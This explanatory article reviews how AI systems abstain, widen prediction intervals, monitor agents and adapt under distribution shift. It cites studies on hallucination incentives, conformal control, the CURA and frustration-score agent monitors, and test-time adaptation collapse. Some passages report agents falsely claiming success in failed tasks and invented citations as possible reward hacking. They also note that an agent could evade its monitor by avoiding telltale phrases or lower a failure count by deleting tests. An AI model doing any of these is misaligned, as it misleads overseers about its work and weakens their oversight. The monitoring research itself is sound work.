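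It is harder to show that this incentive caused the guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Learning from example responses and human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. The reduction fits the argument, because this last stage rewards correct answers, but the earlier increase shows that not every stage of post-training encourages guessing.

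*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a related prediction on 12 open models. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. If rewards for looking well sourced were responsible, the rise should have been largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, but it was not. Post-trained models invented far more citations when asked to provide them, but this may simply be because they follow instructions more closely. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change the reward during training.

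Language models abstain more when told the penalty for errors, but still not as often as they should. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining. But when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Incentives during earlier training may have left the models overconfident, and changing the scoring rules afterwards did not correct this.

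### Training a model to abstain

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides direct evidence that rewards affect abstention. The usual reward was one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The experiment changed it to also give a point for expressing uncertainty. The model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely abstained before. After training, it abstained on 55 per cent of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 per cent. For every 100 questions, it now gave about 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones.

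A model could get the maximum score under the new reward by always expressing uncertainty. A smaller reward for abstaining may be safer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Penalising errors can also make a model abstain too often. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an error −3 and an abstention 0. A model that is right half the time would average 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point per question if it answered everything, so training pushes it to answer less. If training reduces answering on all questions together, the model also abstains on those it would get right 90 per cent of the time, even though answering them scores 0.6 points each on average.

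Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model that learns to abstain may get stuck doing so. If it answers with probability *P*, the training signal that could restore the good answers is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time. Developers usually add a penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but the pull from that penalty shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1 towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a test model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model eventually started answering again, but it was tried in only one run.

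Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Besides a reward for being correct, it earns

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.70. The decision to abstain comes later, when the operator sets a threshold for the reported confidence.

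### Setting the threshold from outside

A threshold outside the model also lets an operator adjust the answer rate without retraining. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and, by default, 0 for abstaining. TruthRL taught the models to abstain, but raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 changed their answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

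At the same answer rate, 27 per cent of TruthRL's answers were wrong on average, compared with 31 per cent for the original models with a semantic-entropy threshold. TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline, so nearly all of its advantage came from giving better answers. The researchers therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This reduced the error rate to 26 per cent and kept the threshold adjustable. With R-Tuning, an older method that teaches abstention by example, 29 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 24 per cent for the untrained model with a semantic-entropy threshold.

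An operator may want a guarantee as well as a lower error rate. The method of Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tries several thresholds on held-out questions with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers that pass:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

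Here *n* is the number of answers that pass and γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. Suppose the operator tries ten thresholds and wants 95 per cent confidence in the final choice, so γ is 0.05/10. If 1,000 answers pass and 4 per cent are wrong, the upper limit is about 9 per cent. With 200 answers, the same error rate gives a limit of nearly 16 per cent. The method chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the limit below the operator's target. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports that it is unattainable.

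Like conformal prediction, this guarantee requires new questions to resemble the held-out ones, so it can fail under distribution shift.

### Between answering and refusing

Some measures do not count the correct answers lost when a model refuses too often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two models. One answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while the other answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first model answers only 0.05 per cent of all questions wrongly, compared with 8 per cent for the second, but it also answers only about 5 per cent correctly, compared with 72 per cent.

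A model can also give a response between a full answer and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions. For example, "sometime in autumn" may be a better answer than an invented exact date. Most tests give no credit for such responses, but AA-Omniscience counts partly correct answers separately from errors, and AbstentionBench counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions.

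A model can reduce its uncertainty by looking something up. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining, and 0.08 for a search, which finds the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If a failed search leaves the model's chance of being right unchanged, its best choices are as follows.

| Chance of being right | First step | If the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Answer | – |
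| 70 to 90% | Search | Give the original answer, with a caveat |
| Below 70% | Search | Abstain |

Without the search, Chow's rule would set the threshold for answering at 70 per cent. When the model can search, it is worth checking some answers that it would otherwise have given straight away. Applying these thresholds still requires a good estimate of confidence, and an overconfident model will skip searches it needs.

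Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit this kind of work, because they can pass hard questions to other tools. Kalai and colleagues caution that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Search also can't supply facts that only the user has, such as the dog's weight, so the model has to ask for them.

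## Can an AI system's alarm rise and subside at the right times?

An alarm that covers a stream of predictions, or an AI agent's work on a long task, has to stop as well as start, whereas a model that declines a single question has nothing to switch off afterwards. Engineers can limit a continuing alarm by feeding the model's errors back into it, by letting a running score decay, or by sounding it only when a score crosses a threshold. Only feedback from errors makes the end of the alarm depend on whether the problem has ended.

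### Feedback from errors

Split conformal prediction keeps its intervals at the same width even if a shift makes the model's errors much larger. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every prediction, once the correct answer arrives:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, and err(t) is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ sets how fast the working value α(t) adjusts. Each interval is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α(t) of the errors in the calibration data, so a lower α(t) gives a wider interval.

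With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits restore what one miss took away, so α(t) holds steady on average when one interval in ten misses. The method makes no assumptions about the data, yet after *T* predictions it guarantees that

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ*T*)

If α(t) starts at 0.1, the bound after 1,000 predictions is 0.019, which puts the miss rate between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent. The guarantee holds because α(t) can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, which pushes α(t) back up. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, which pushes α(t) back down.

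A smaller γ makes the intervals steadier but weakens the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 0.181 after 1,000 predictions. They predicted share-price volatility with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Intervals with a fixed α failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with the adaptive intervals stayed close to the target.

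Useless intervals can also satisfy the guarantee. Suppose the office model's errors never exceeded 2 °C in the summer calibration data but are always 5 °C in January. Every finite interval then misses, and the method settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine infinitely wide intervals. Coverage is exactly 90 per cent, but the intervals provide no information. Regularly adding recent errors to the calibration data, as Gibbs and Candès recommend, reduces this risk.

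Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid the infinite intervals by adjusting the width itself:

new half-width = old half-width + η(err − α)

If η is 1 °C and the target is 0.1, a miss adds 0.9 °C to the interval's half-width and a hit removes 0.1 °C. When the office model's errors jump from 1 °C to 5 °C, an interval of ±1 °C grows to ±5.5 °C after five misses. Once the errors return to 1 °C, the interval takes 45 hits to shrink back to ±1 °C. With hourly readings, the response rises in five hours and subsides over about two days.

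Engineers call this integral control, because the width depends on the sum of all past deviations from the target. It avoids the radiator valve's lasting shortfall, because an interval can stay wide after the miss rate has returned to its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a stronger correction for large accumulated errors and a second model that predicts the next error, which is a form of feedforward. They tested the full controller on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official forecast's 80 per cent intervals missed eight times and the controller's missed three. The second model had learned from similar errors in other states.

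Later work makes the settings less critical. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know the size of the shift in advance, and *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers that respond at different speeds.

### When correct answers arrive late or never

All these controllers need to know whether each interval missed the true value. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when this information arrives several steps late. With a delay of ten steps, their method in effect runs ten separate sequences of updates, each learning from every tenth prediction. The bound on the miss rate becomes ten times as loose, so the 0.019 in the earlier example grows to 0.19.

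In their simulations, longer delays made the temporary failures after an abrupt shift more severe. When errors were correlated over time, large steps worked best if feedback arrived well before the correlation faded. Once the delay was about as long as the correlation lasted, the smallest steps generally scored best, because the feedback reflected conditions that had already passed. When errors were purely random, leaving no change to adapt to, large steps worsened a combined measure of width and misses by about 7 per cent and did not improve coverage.

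Late feedback can also make a controller overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the model may issue several predictions before the effect of an update becomes visible. Tracking every prediction until its answer arrives also takes storage, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that lose some feedback because they can't track it all.

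Sometimes a system never receives the correct answer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier that must either give a set of possible labels for an input or ask for the correct one, but can't do both. Over *T* inputs, the method asks at random on a share equal to 1/∛*T*, which is 10 per cent of 1,000 inputs but 1 per cent of a million. The possible shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate, even if an adversary chose the data in advance. These requests work like probe tasks from current conditions, and someone still has to answer them.

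### A score that fades with time

Nobody may know whether an AI agent has succeeded until it has taken dozens of actions. A monitor can meanwhile add up signs of trouble and let the total decay:

new score = old score × 2^(−seconds since last action / half-life) + new signs of trouble

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested a score of this kind on 20 recorded runs, each 25 to 59 actions long, in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The score ranged from 0 to 1. Without new signals, it settled towards 0.1, with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil calls it "frustration" because it comes from a model of human emotion, but it is only a number that software calculates from the agent's actions.

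A level trigger fires at every action when the score is at least 0.7. An edge trigger fires only when the score rises across 0.7, and in Modgil's version it can't fire again until the score has dropped below 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis, as in the thermostat. The recordings did not include the time of each action, so Modgil replayed them with equal artificial intervals between actions. The table gives the median number of firings per run, with the range in brackets.

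| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Level trigger | Edge trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 (3–47) | 1 (1–1) |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 (0–47) | 1 (0–2) |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 (0–28) | 1 (0–2) |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 (0–5) | 0 (0–1) |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agents took the same actions in every row. With one second between actions, the level trigger fired constantly once the score reached 0.7. With a minute between actions it hardly fired, and with 150 seconds it never did.

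A simpler score that Modgil also tested shows why. It has the same half-life and adds 0.15 for each failed action. If every action fails, it settles at

0.15 / (1 − 2^(−gap/150))

With 60 seconds between actions, the formula gives 0.62, so the trigger can't fire even if every action fails. With one second between actions, it gives more than 30, so the score soon reaches its maximum of 1 and stays there even if many actions succeed.

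The edge trigger fired zero to three times per run in every test, including some with irregular gaps. This avoids constant repetition, but the trigger uses the same score, so it also goes silent at long gaps. An operator also can't tell from a single firing whether the trouble has continued.

CUSUM, the running total that can detect a shift across many inputs, counts observations instead of seconds. Modgil's version adds 0.9 for a failed action, subtracts 0.1 for a successful one and fires at 1. It fired at exactly the same actions however much time passed between them, but it still may not be well timed. Two failures close together are enough to set it off. After that, if 30 per cent of actions fail, the total rises by an average of 0.2 per action, so it rarely drops back below the threshold. In the recorded runs, between 9 and 64 per cent of actions failed.

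### Corrections, and the problem of human timing

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) reported that agents built up frustration faster than it decayed, but the software had set the time between actions to zero, so the frustration score never decayed. A later correction identified a more basic fault in the monitor. None of its eight rules could lower the score, and none of the 765 signals it produced across the 20 runs did. The agents' text contained language that suggested recovery at 43 of 714 steps, but the monitor could not lower the score in response, so the missing recovery was due to the monitor rather than the agents.

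*Bistable by Construction* has three corrections of its own. The first is that the measured gaps between real actions, which had a median of 1.53 seconds, came from a simple script running a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, not from the logging tool named in the first version. The second withdraws a correlation between the two scores' critical gaps as evidence, because the agents' error rates explained it entirely. The third narrows the claim that real coding agents work fast enough to cause a constant alarm. According to the correction, sessions in a companion study of a slower production system with more capable models were shorter and contained too little evidence for the score to reach its maximum.

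None of the triggers matched the moments when people would have stepped in. Three annotators marked the actions in one 56-action run at which somebody should intervene. The triggers designed to detect changes fired nine times, and only two of those firings fell on an action that at least two annotators had marked. Both came from a trigger that fired so often that Modgil attributes the matches to chance.

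The annotators hardly agreed, though. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists. Their agreement scored 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models given the same instructions did no better as judges. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended stepping in, and larger models matched the main annotator only weakly. With one labelled run and such inconsistent labels, the test can't show which trigger has the best timing. A more useful test might measure whether stepping in at a given moment improves the result.

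### An alarm tested against failed tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) judged their alarm by whether the task eventually failed, which avoids having to agree on when the alarm should have sounded. They monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and commands. The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, six ended when it ran out of steps, and one ended when a content filter stopped it.

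The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. This may be partly because its instructions reserved the tool for unrecoverable errors and barred the agent from questioning an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the check. A weaker agent on the same tasks declared failure 142 times, although more than half of its claims of success were false.

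CURA ignores the agent's final claim and monitors its behaviour. At each step it measures six things:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning includes phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step is in its duration, length and effect on the screen
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- how much text the agent produces
- how widely its steps are spread across different screens
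- how new the current screen is

Software compares each measurement with its usual value in successful runs and adds the differences, with signs chosen so that a higher sum *S* means more risk. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) then adds *S* − 0.5 to its total at each step.

With a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, the alarm sounds when the total reaches about 17. That takes 12 steps if *S* stays at 2 and 34 steps if it stays at 1. Ordinary steps, for which *S* averages zero, bring the total down again.

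The researchers chose the threshold using successful runs only. They started high and lowered it in stages, testing each time whether the data were strong enough to show that the false-alarm rate was below the limit. They stopped when a threshold failed this test and kept the last one that had passed. With 290 successful runs and a limit of 10 per cent, a threshold passes only if it causes no more than 20 false alarms. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within the limit, but no guarantee about how many failures the alarm detects.

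*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related method that compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. To limit false alarms to 10 per cent of successful runs, the monitor sounds the alarm when the scores are ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. If both likelihoods are accurate, the limit holds however often the monitor checks.

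The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms whose thresholds were set in the same way. One tracks the total amount of text the agent has produced, and the other sounds after a fixed number of steps.

| False-alarm limit | CURA's false alarms | Failures CURA detected | Median warning before the end | Failures detected from text produced | Failures detected from step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
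| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 38% | 47% |

CURA had little advantage at the strictest limit and a clear one at the loosest. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly held back some successful runs from fitting and calibration, CURA's detection rates fell to 24, 41 and 56 per cent.

A CUSUM needs time to build up, so CURA misses short failures. At the 10 per cent limit, it detected 61 per cent of failures in tasks that used several applications, which tended to last longer. It detected two of nine in the web browser and none of five in the word processor and media player. It also can't detect a mistaken belief that the agent acts on efficiently. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan without any sign of trouble. The plan rested on wrong assumptions and would have scored 0.29, while the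 same agent scored 0.99 with the right content.

The alarm is itself vulnerable to distribution shift. When the researchers gave the planning work to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, the false-alarm rate tripled. The limit applies only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration, so operators have to recalibrate after such a change. Kumar and colleagues also warn that an agent with a reason to evade the monitor could easily do so, for example by avoiding the telltale phrases. They advise against ever training an agent against its own monitor.

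When the agent simply stopped at an alarm, false alarms ended some tasks it would have completed. At a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, stopping reduced the text the agent produced by 28 per cent, but also reduced the share of completed tasks from 80 to 72 per cent. In another test, an alarm triggered advice from Claude Opus 5. This happened in 38 of 70 reruns of failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Using Claude Opus 5 as the planner for all the failed tasks also produced 23 successes. The researchers note that 13 of the successes in each group could be due to ordinary variation between reruns.

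### What ends the alarm?

The heat shock response subsides when the cell again has enough free Hsp70 to hold Hsf1 inactive. Modgil's score falls as time passes, so if an agent with the maximum score waits a minute and a half for approval, the score drops below 0.7 and the level trigger stops, even if every test of the agent's code still fails. CURA's total drops after a series of ordinary-looking steps, which may mean that the agent has recovered or that its mistakes now look ordinary.

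Adaptive conformal inference comes closer to the cell's stress response because correct answers determine when its intervals narrow. But wider intervals reduce misses by making predictions less precise, without repairing the model, and they stay wide under a permanent shift.

Cells also use timers. Phosphorylated eIF2 can subside while stress continues, but the build-up of CHOP still reflects that stress. An agent's monitor could similarly combine an edge trigger, which alerts an operator once, with a count of unresolved failures. If three tests fail, the count rises to three and falls only as those tests pass, however long the agent waits or however many routine actions it takes.

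Kumar and colleagues recommend a similar way to detect agents stuck in a loop, using a measure of progress such as a completed milestone or a changed file, but they did not build it into CURA. A count of failed tests would also need protection from the agent, which could otherwise lower the count by deleting tests. The count would have stayed at zero throughout the document-editing task unless a test had covered the plan's mistaken assumptions.

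## Can a model repair itself under shift without making things worse?

Unlike abstention and wider intervals, test-time adaptation is meant to repair the model itself. It changes the model's parameters during use, based on unlabeled incoming data. This often helps at first, but over long runs several well-known methods have left models less accurate than they were without adaptation.

### Tent, step by step

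One of the simplest methods comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It works on networks with normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature:

normalised value = (feature − mean) / standard deviation

output = γ × normalised value + β

Normally the means and standard deviations come from the training data, and γ and β keep the values they had at the end of training. Tent changes all four as each batch of new inputs arrives:

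1. It recalculates the means and standard deviations from the batch, which can cancel simple changes such as darker pictures.
2. It runs the model on the batch and calculates the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It works out how a small change in each γ and β would affect that entropy.
4. It moves γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, ready for the next batch.

γ and β make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are right more often and corrupted images make predictions less confident. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, recalculating the means and standard deviations alone gave an error rate of 49.9 per cent, and Tent reduced it to 44.0 per cent. But when they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, a harder shift, Tent raised the error rate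 from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

Lowering entropy makes a model more confident whether or not it is right. Suppose the office classifier has only two labels, "windows open" and "closed up". It computes a number *z* for each reading, and its probability for "windows open" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). To keep the example small, let adaptation change only one parameter, a shift *b* that is added to every *z*. Following the slope of the entropy gives

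change in *b* = step size × average of *z* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Each reading raises *b* if its *z* is positive and lowers it if its *z* is negative, so *b* moves in the direction the batch already leans. On a January day all the windows are closed, but the model predicts "windows open" for two out of three readings. The table shows its probability for "windows open" before and after five updates on these readings, with a step size of 1.

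| | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Average entropy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82% | 82% | 38% | 0.78 bits | 1 of 3 |
| After | 89% | 89% | 53% | 0.66 bits | 0 of 3 |

Entropy has fallen, so the model has improved by Tent's measure. If the windows had been open, the same five updates would have corrected its only mistake. With a thousand classes, wrong answers may be spread across many classes and partly cancel out, so a model can sometimes improve even when most of its answers are wrong.

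The heat shock signal falls once the cell has enough free Hsp70 again, but Tent's signal can fall with no repair at all.

### Collapse over long runs

Early tests restored the original model before each new kind of corruption, which hid any damage that built up. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) instead created streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption fades as another grows. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model. The table shows average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

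| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New means and standard deviations only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recalculating the means and standard deviations did not cause collapse, because errors can't carry over from one batch to the next. EATA gives more weight to confident predictions, skips repetitive ones and penalises large changes from the original parameter values. It avoided collapse with this network but not with a vision transformer. There it scored 38.5 per cent on the medium stream, against 42.0 per cent without adaptation. RDumb makes similar updates without the penalty and restores the original model every 1,000 batches.

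Many later methods add a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the adapting model that supplies provisional labels. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this mostly delays collapse. At each update, the teacher's new parameters are typically a weighted average of 99.9 per cent its old ones and 0.1 per cent the adapting model's. The original model's share therefore falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and to less than 1 per cent after 5,000, when the teacher consists almost entirely of past versions of the model it is supposed to correct.

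On long streams, mostly standard tests repeated 20 times, four methods of this kind scored at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests. When Sójka and colleagues used the frozen original model as the teacher, this happened in only three. But the frozen teacher also limited useful adaptation. It reduced one method's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet from 53 to 35 per cent, still above the unadapted model's 18 per cent.

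Short tests can still give a reassuring result. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports no collapse for Tent over 256 batches of small corrupted images. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4 per cent on the first encounter to 76.4 per cent on the second. But when Sójka and colleagues ran Tent on the same collection for about 47,000 batches, its accuracy averaged 20 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without adaptation.

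### Resets in proportion to the damage

A fixed schedule like RDumb's will sometimes reset a healthy model and sometimes leave a collapsing one running. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use a sign of collapse as the trigger. A collapsing model assigns almost every input to a few classes, so their method measures how concentrated the predictions in each batch are. If this concentration rises above its own running average, the method resets part of the network:

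share of layers reset = minimum share + constant × (concentration − running average)

It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The reset is therefore a graded response.

On the hardest of Press and colleagues' streams, an adaptation method called ROID reached 12.5 per cent accuracy alone, 15.4 per cent with full resets every 1,000 batches and 22.2 per cent with graded resets. In a separate comparison, making every triggered reset a full one cut accuracy from 21.4 to 16.0 per cent. Graded resets helped much less on the easy stream, where they raised ROID's accuracy from 49.9 to 51.4 per cent. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small held-out part of the hardest stream, which may have favoured their method there.

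Concentrated predictions can also be correct, for instance when a camera records only buses for an hour. The running average accounts for a lasting imbalance but not a sudden one. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and improved accuracy in one test. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a trigger that uses one stored example per class, so it does not depend on the mix of incoming classes. It restores the original model when the current model assigns more than a quarter of these examples to a single class. Like old probe tasks, the stored examples can reveal damage to the model but not a change in the world.

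### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Collapse is an extreme failure, and an operator may want to know about smaller losses of accuracy. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate a minimum error rate without labels from the new data:

error rate in use ≥ share of new inputs flagged as uncertain − share of calibration inputs flagged although the answer was right

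If the monitor flags 35 per cent of new inputs, and 10 per cent of the calibration inputs were flagged although the model answered them correctly, at least 25 per cent of the new answers should be wrong. The alarm sounds when this minimum, after allowing for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was capped at 20 per cent.

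The inequality assumes that the shift doesn't cause many more correct answers to be flagged, or that missed errors offset the increase. This usually held in Schirmer and colleagues' tests, but an operator would need labels to check it. Adaptation with Tent also makes a model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. The monitor therefore uses 1,000 stored, labelled examples to choose a new threshold for each new version of the model. With this correction, it detected the collapse of a model that the researchers had deliberately driven to give every image the same label.

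The alarm uses the average error since the start of the run, so it reacts slowly to a late failure. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent and the error rate jumps from 10 to 90 per cent. Ignoring the margin for chance, the average takes 67 more batches to cross the limit if the jump comes after 1,000 batches, and 667 more if it comes after 10,000.

### Using a few labels to choose

Measuring accuracy against labels can show whether adaptation is helping. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a model trained on photographs and tested it on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. One form of adaptation, which recalculates the normalisation statistics and averages the predictions for each picture and its mirror image, worked well when the styles arrived mixed or one after another. When the pictures arrived grouped by class, accuracy fell to 22.6 per cent,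 compared with 50.9 per cent without adaptation. In a batch that contains only dogs, normalisation subtracts features that all dogs share and that the model needs to recognise them.

The PORTAL controller keeps the unadapted model as one of several candidates. It requests labels for inputs on which the candidates disagree and stops when further labels can't change its choice. On the grouped pictures it scored 51.3 per cent. In another test, always using an adapted prediction lost 5.8 percentage points, but using it only when three labels per batch favoured it gained 2.3 points. The labelled inputs have to be representative, because a biased selection can make the controller more certain of the wrong choice. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) proves that the original model's confidence alone can be insufficient for deciding which of its predictions to change.

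### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines abstention with a test that every update must pass. Its language models choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible topics of a bank customer's message. A small classifier estimates the risk of error from signals such as the entropy and the gap between the two most likely options. The model answers only if this risk is below a threshold. The researchers certify the threshold in stages on labelled data, much as CURA's designers did. If an alarm detects drift in the stream, the model switches to a stricter threshold when one is available.

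When labelled examples from new conditions arrive, the system takes four steps:

1. It trains a small add-on to the model with 300 new examples and some stored older ones.
2. It compares the updated and current models on 80 new examples kept out of training.
3. It accepts the update if the improvement passes a statistical test and accuracy on older data drops by no more than 5 percentage points.
4. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

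The statistical test uses only the examples that just one of the two versions gets right. If the update corrects eight wrong answers and makes two correct ones wrong, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is 5.5 per cent, which is below the limit of 10 per cent. If it corrects 12 and makes six wrong, the net gain is the same, but the probability is 11.9 per cent and the system rejects the update.

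The table gives results for two small models with a target error rate of 10 per cent. The first three rows show abstention before any updates, with 27 tests on shifted data. The last two show average accuracy after four stages of adaptation.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate on shifted data | 33% | 60% |
| Average error rate among answers | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests that exceeded the target | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
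| Accuracy with SHIFT-JEV | 70.5% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with five other training methods | 66.3–68.1% | 80.3–81.2% |

A simpler risk score, certified on broader data, exceeded the target about as often, in five and three tests. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target to 5 per cent, the full system abstained on nearly all shifted inputs.

One of the four stages contained no shift, and the system rejected the update there in all six runs. It accepted every useful update to the smaller model. For the larger model, it repeatedly rejected a financial news update that improved performance by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, because 80 examples were too few to confirm a gain that small. Most of the smaller model's advantage came from the training method. Removing the acceptance test lowered performance by only 1.2 points, while removing the stored older examples lowered it by 4.8.

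An earlier version updated the model only if its performance had dropped. It skipped a set of customer requests on which the model was doing no worse than before but could have improved a lot, and final accuracy was 4.6 points lower. A trigger based on damage, like the cell's, can miss chances to improve.

Better accuracy did not always make the model usable. In one run, updates raised the smaller model's accuracy on banking messages to 56 per cent, but it still abstained on all of them because no threshold could meet the 10 per cent target. As with conformal prediction, the guarantees don't cover an unseen shift. Small losses could also add up if the system measures each drop from the latest accepted version. Ten updates could each lose 4 points on older data and still pass, although accuracy on such data tended to improve in these experiments.

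### What can the system return to?

The heat shock response changes which genes are active but not the genes themselves, so the cell can return to its earlier state. Tent overwrites the model's original parameters, so the model can return to them only if a copy exists. An operator can easily save one, though a cell has no equivalent. However, a full reset to that copy also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and Lim and colleagues observed a drop in accuracy after each of RDumb's resets. A recovered cell instead keeps its extra chaperones for a while.

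Without a saved copy, a model's chance of recovery may depend on how long it has been changing. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on an artificial language and then trained further on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output but could still use them to predict text that contained them. The internal features behind this ability changed much more slowly. Early damage may therefore be easier to reverse than it appears from the model's output.

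Small added modules make reversal exact. SHIFT-JEV uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*:

weights in use = *W* + *AB*

A rank-16 add-on to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in the matrix itself. Removing the add-on restores the original layer. A bad add-on still does harm while it is in use. If later updates change the same add-on, the operator needs saved versions to undo only the latest update.

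Retrieving information doesn't change a model's parameters. If a language model looks up who holds a public office, an operator can correct its answer by editing a document, and can reverse the edit later. This works for missing or outdated facts, but a document won't help a vision model recognise objects in fog.

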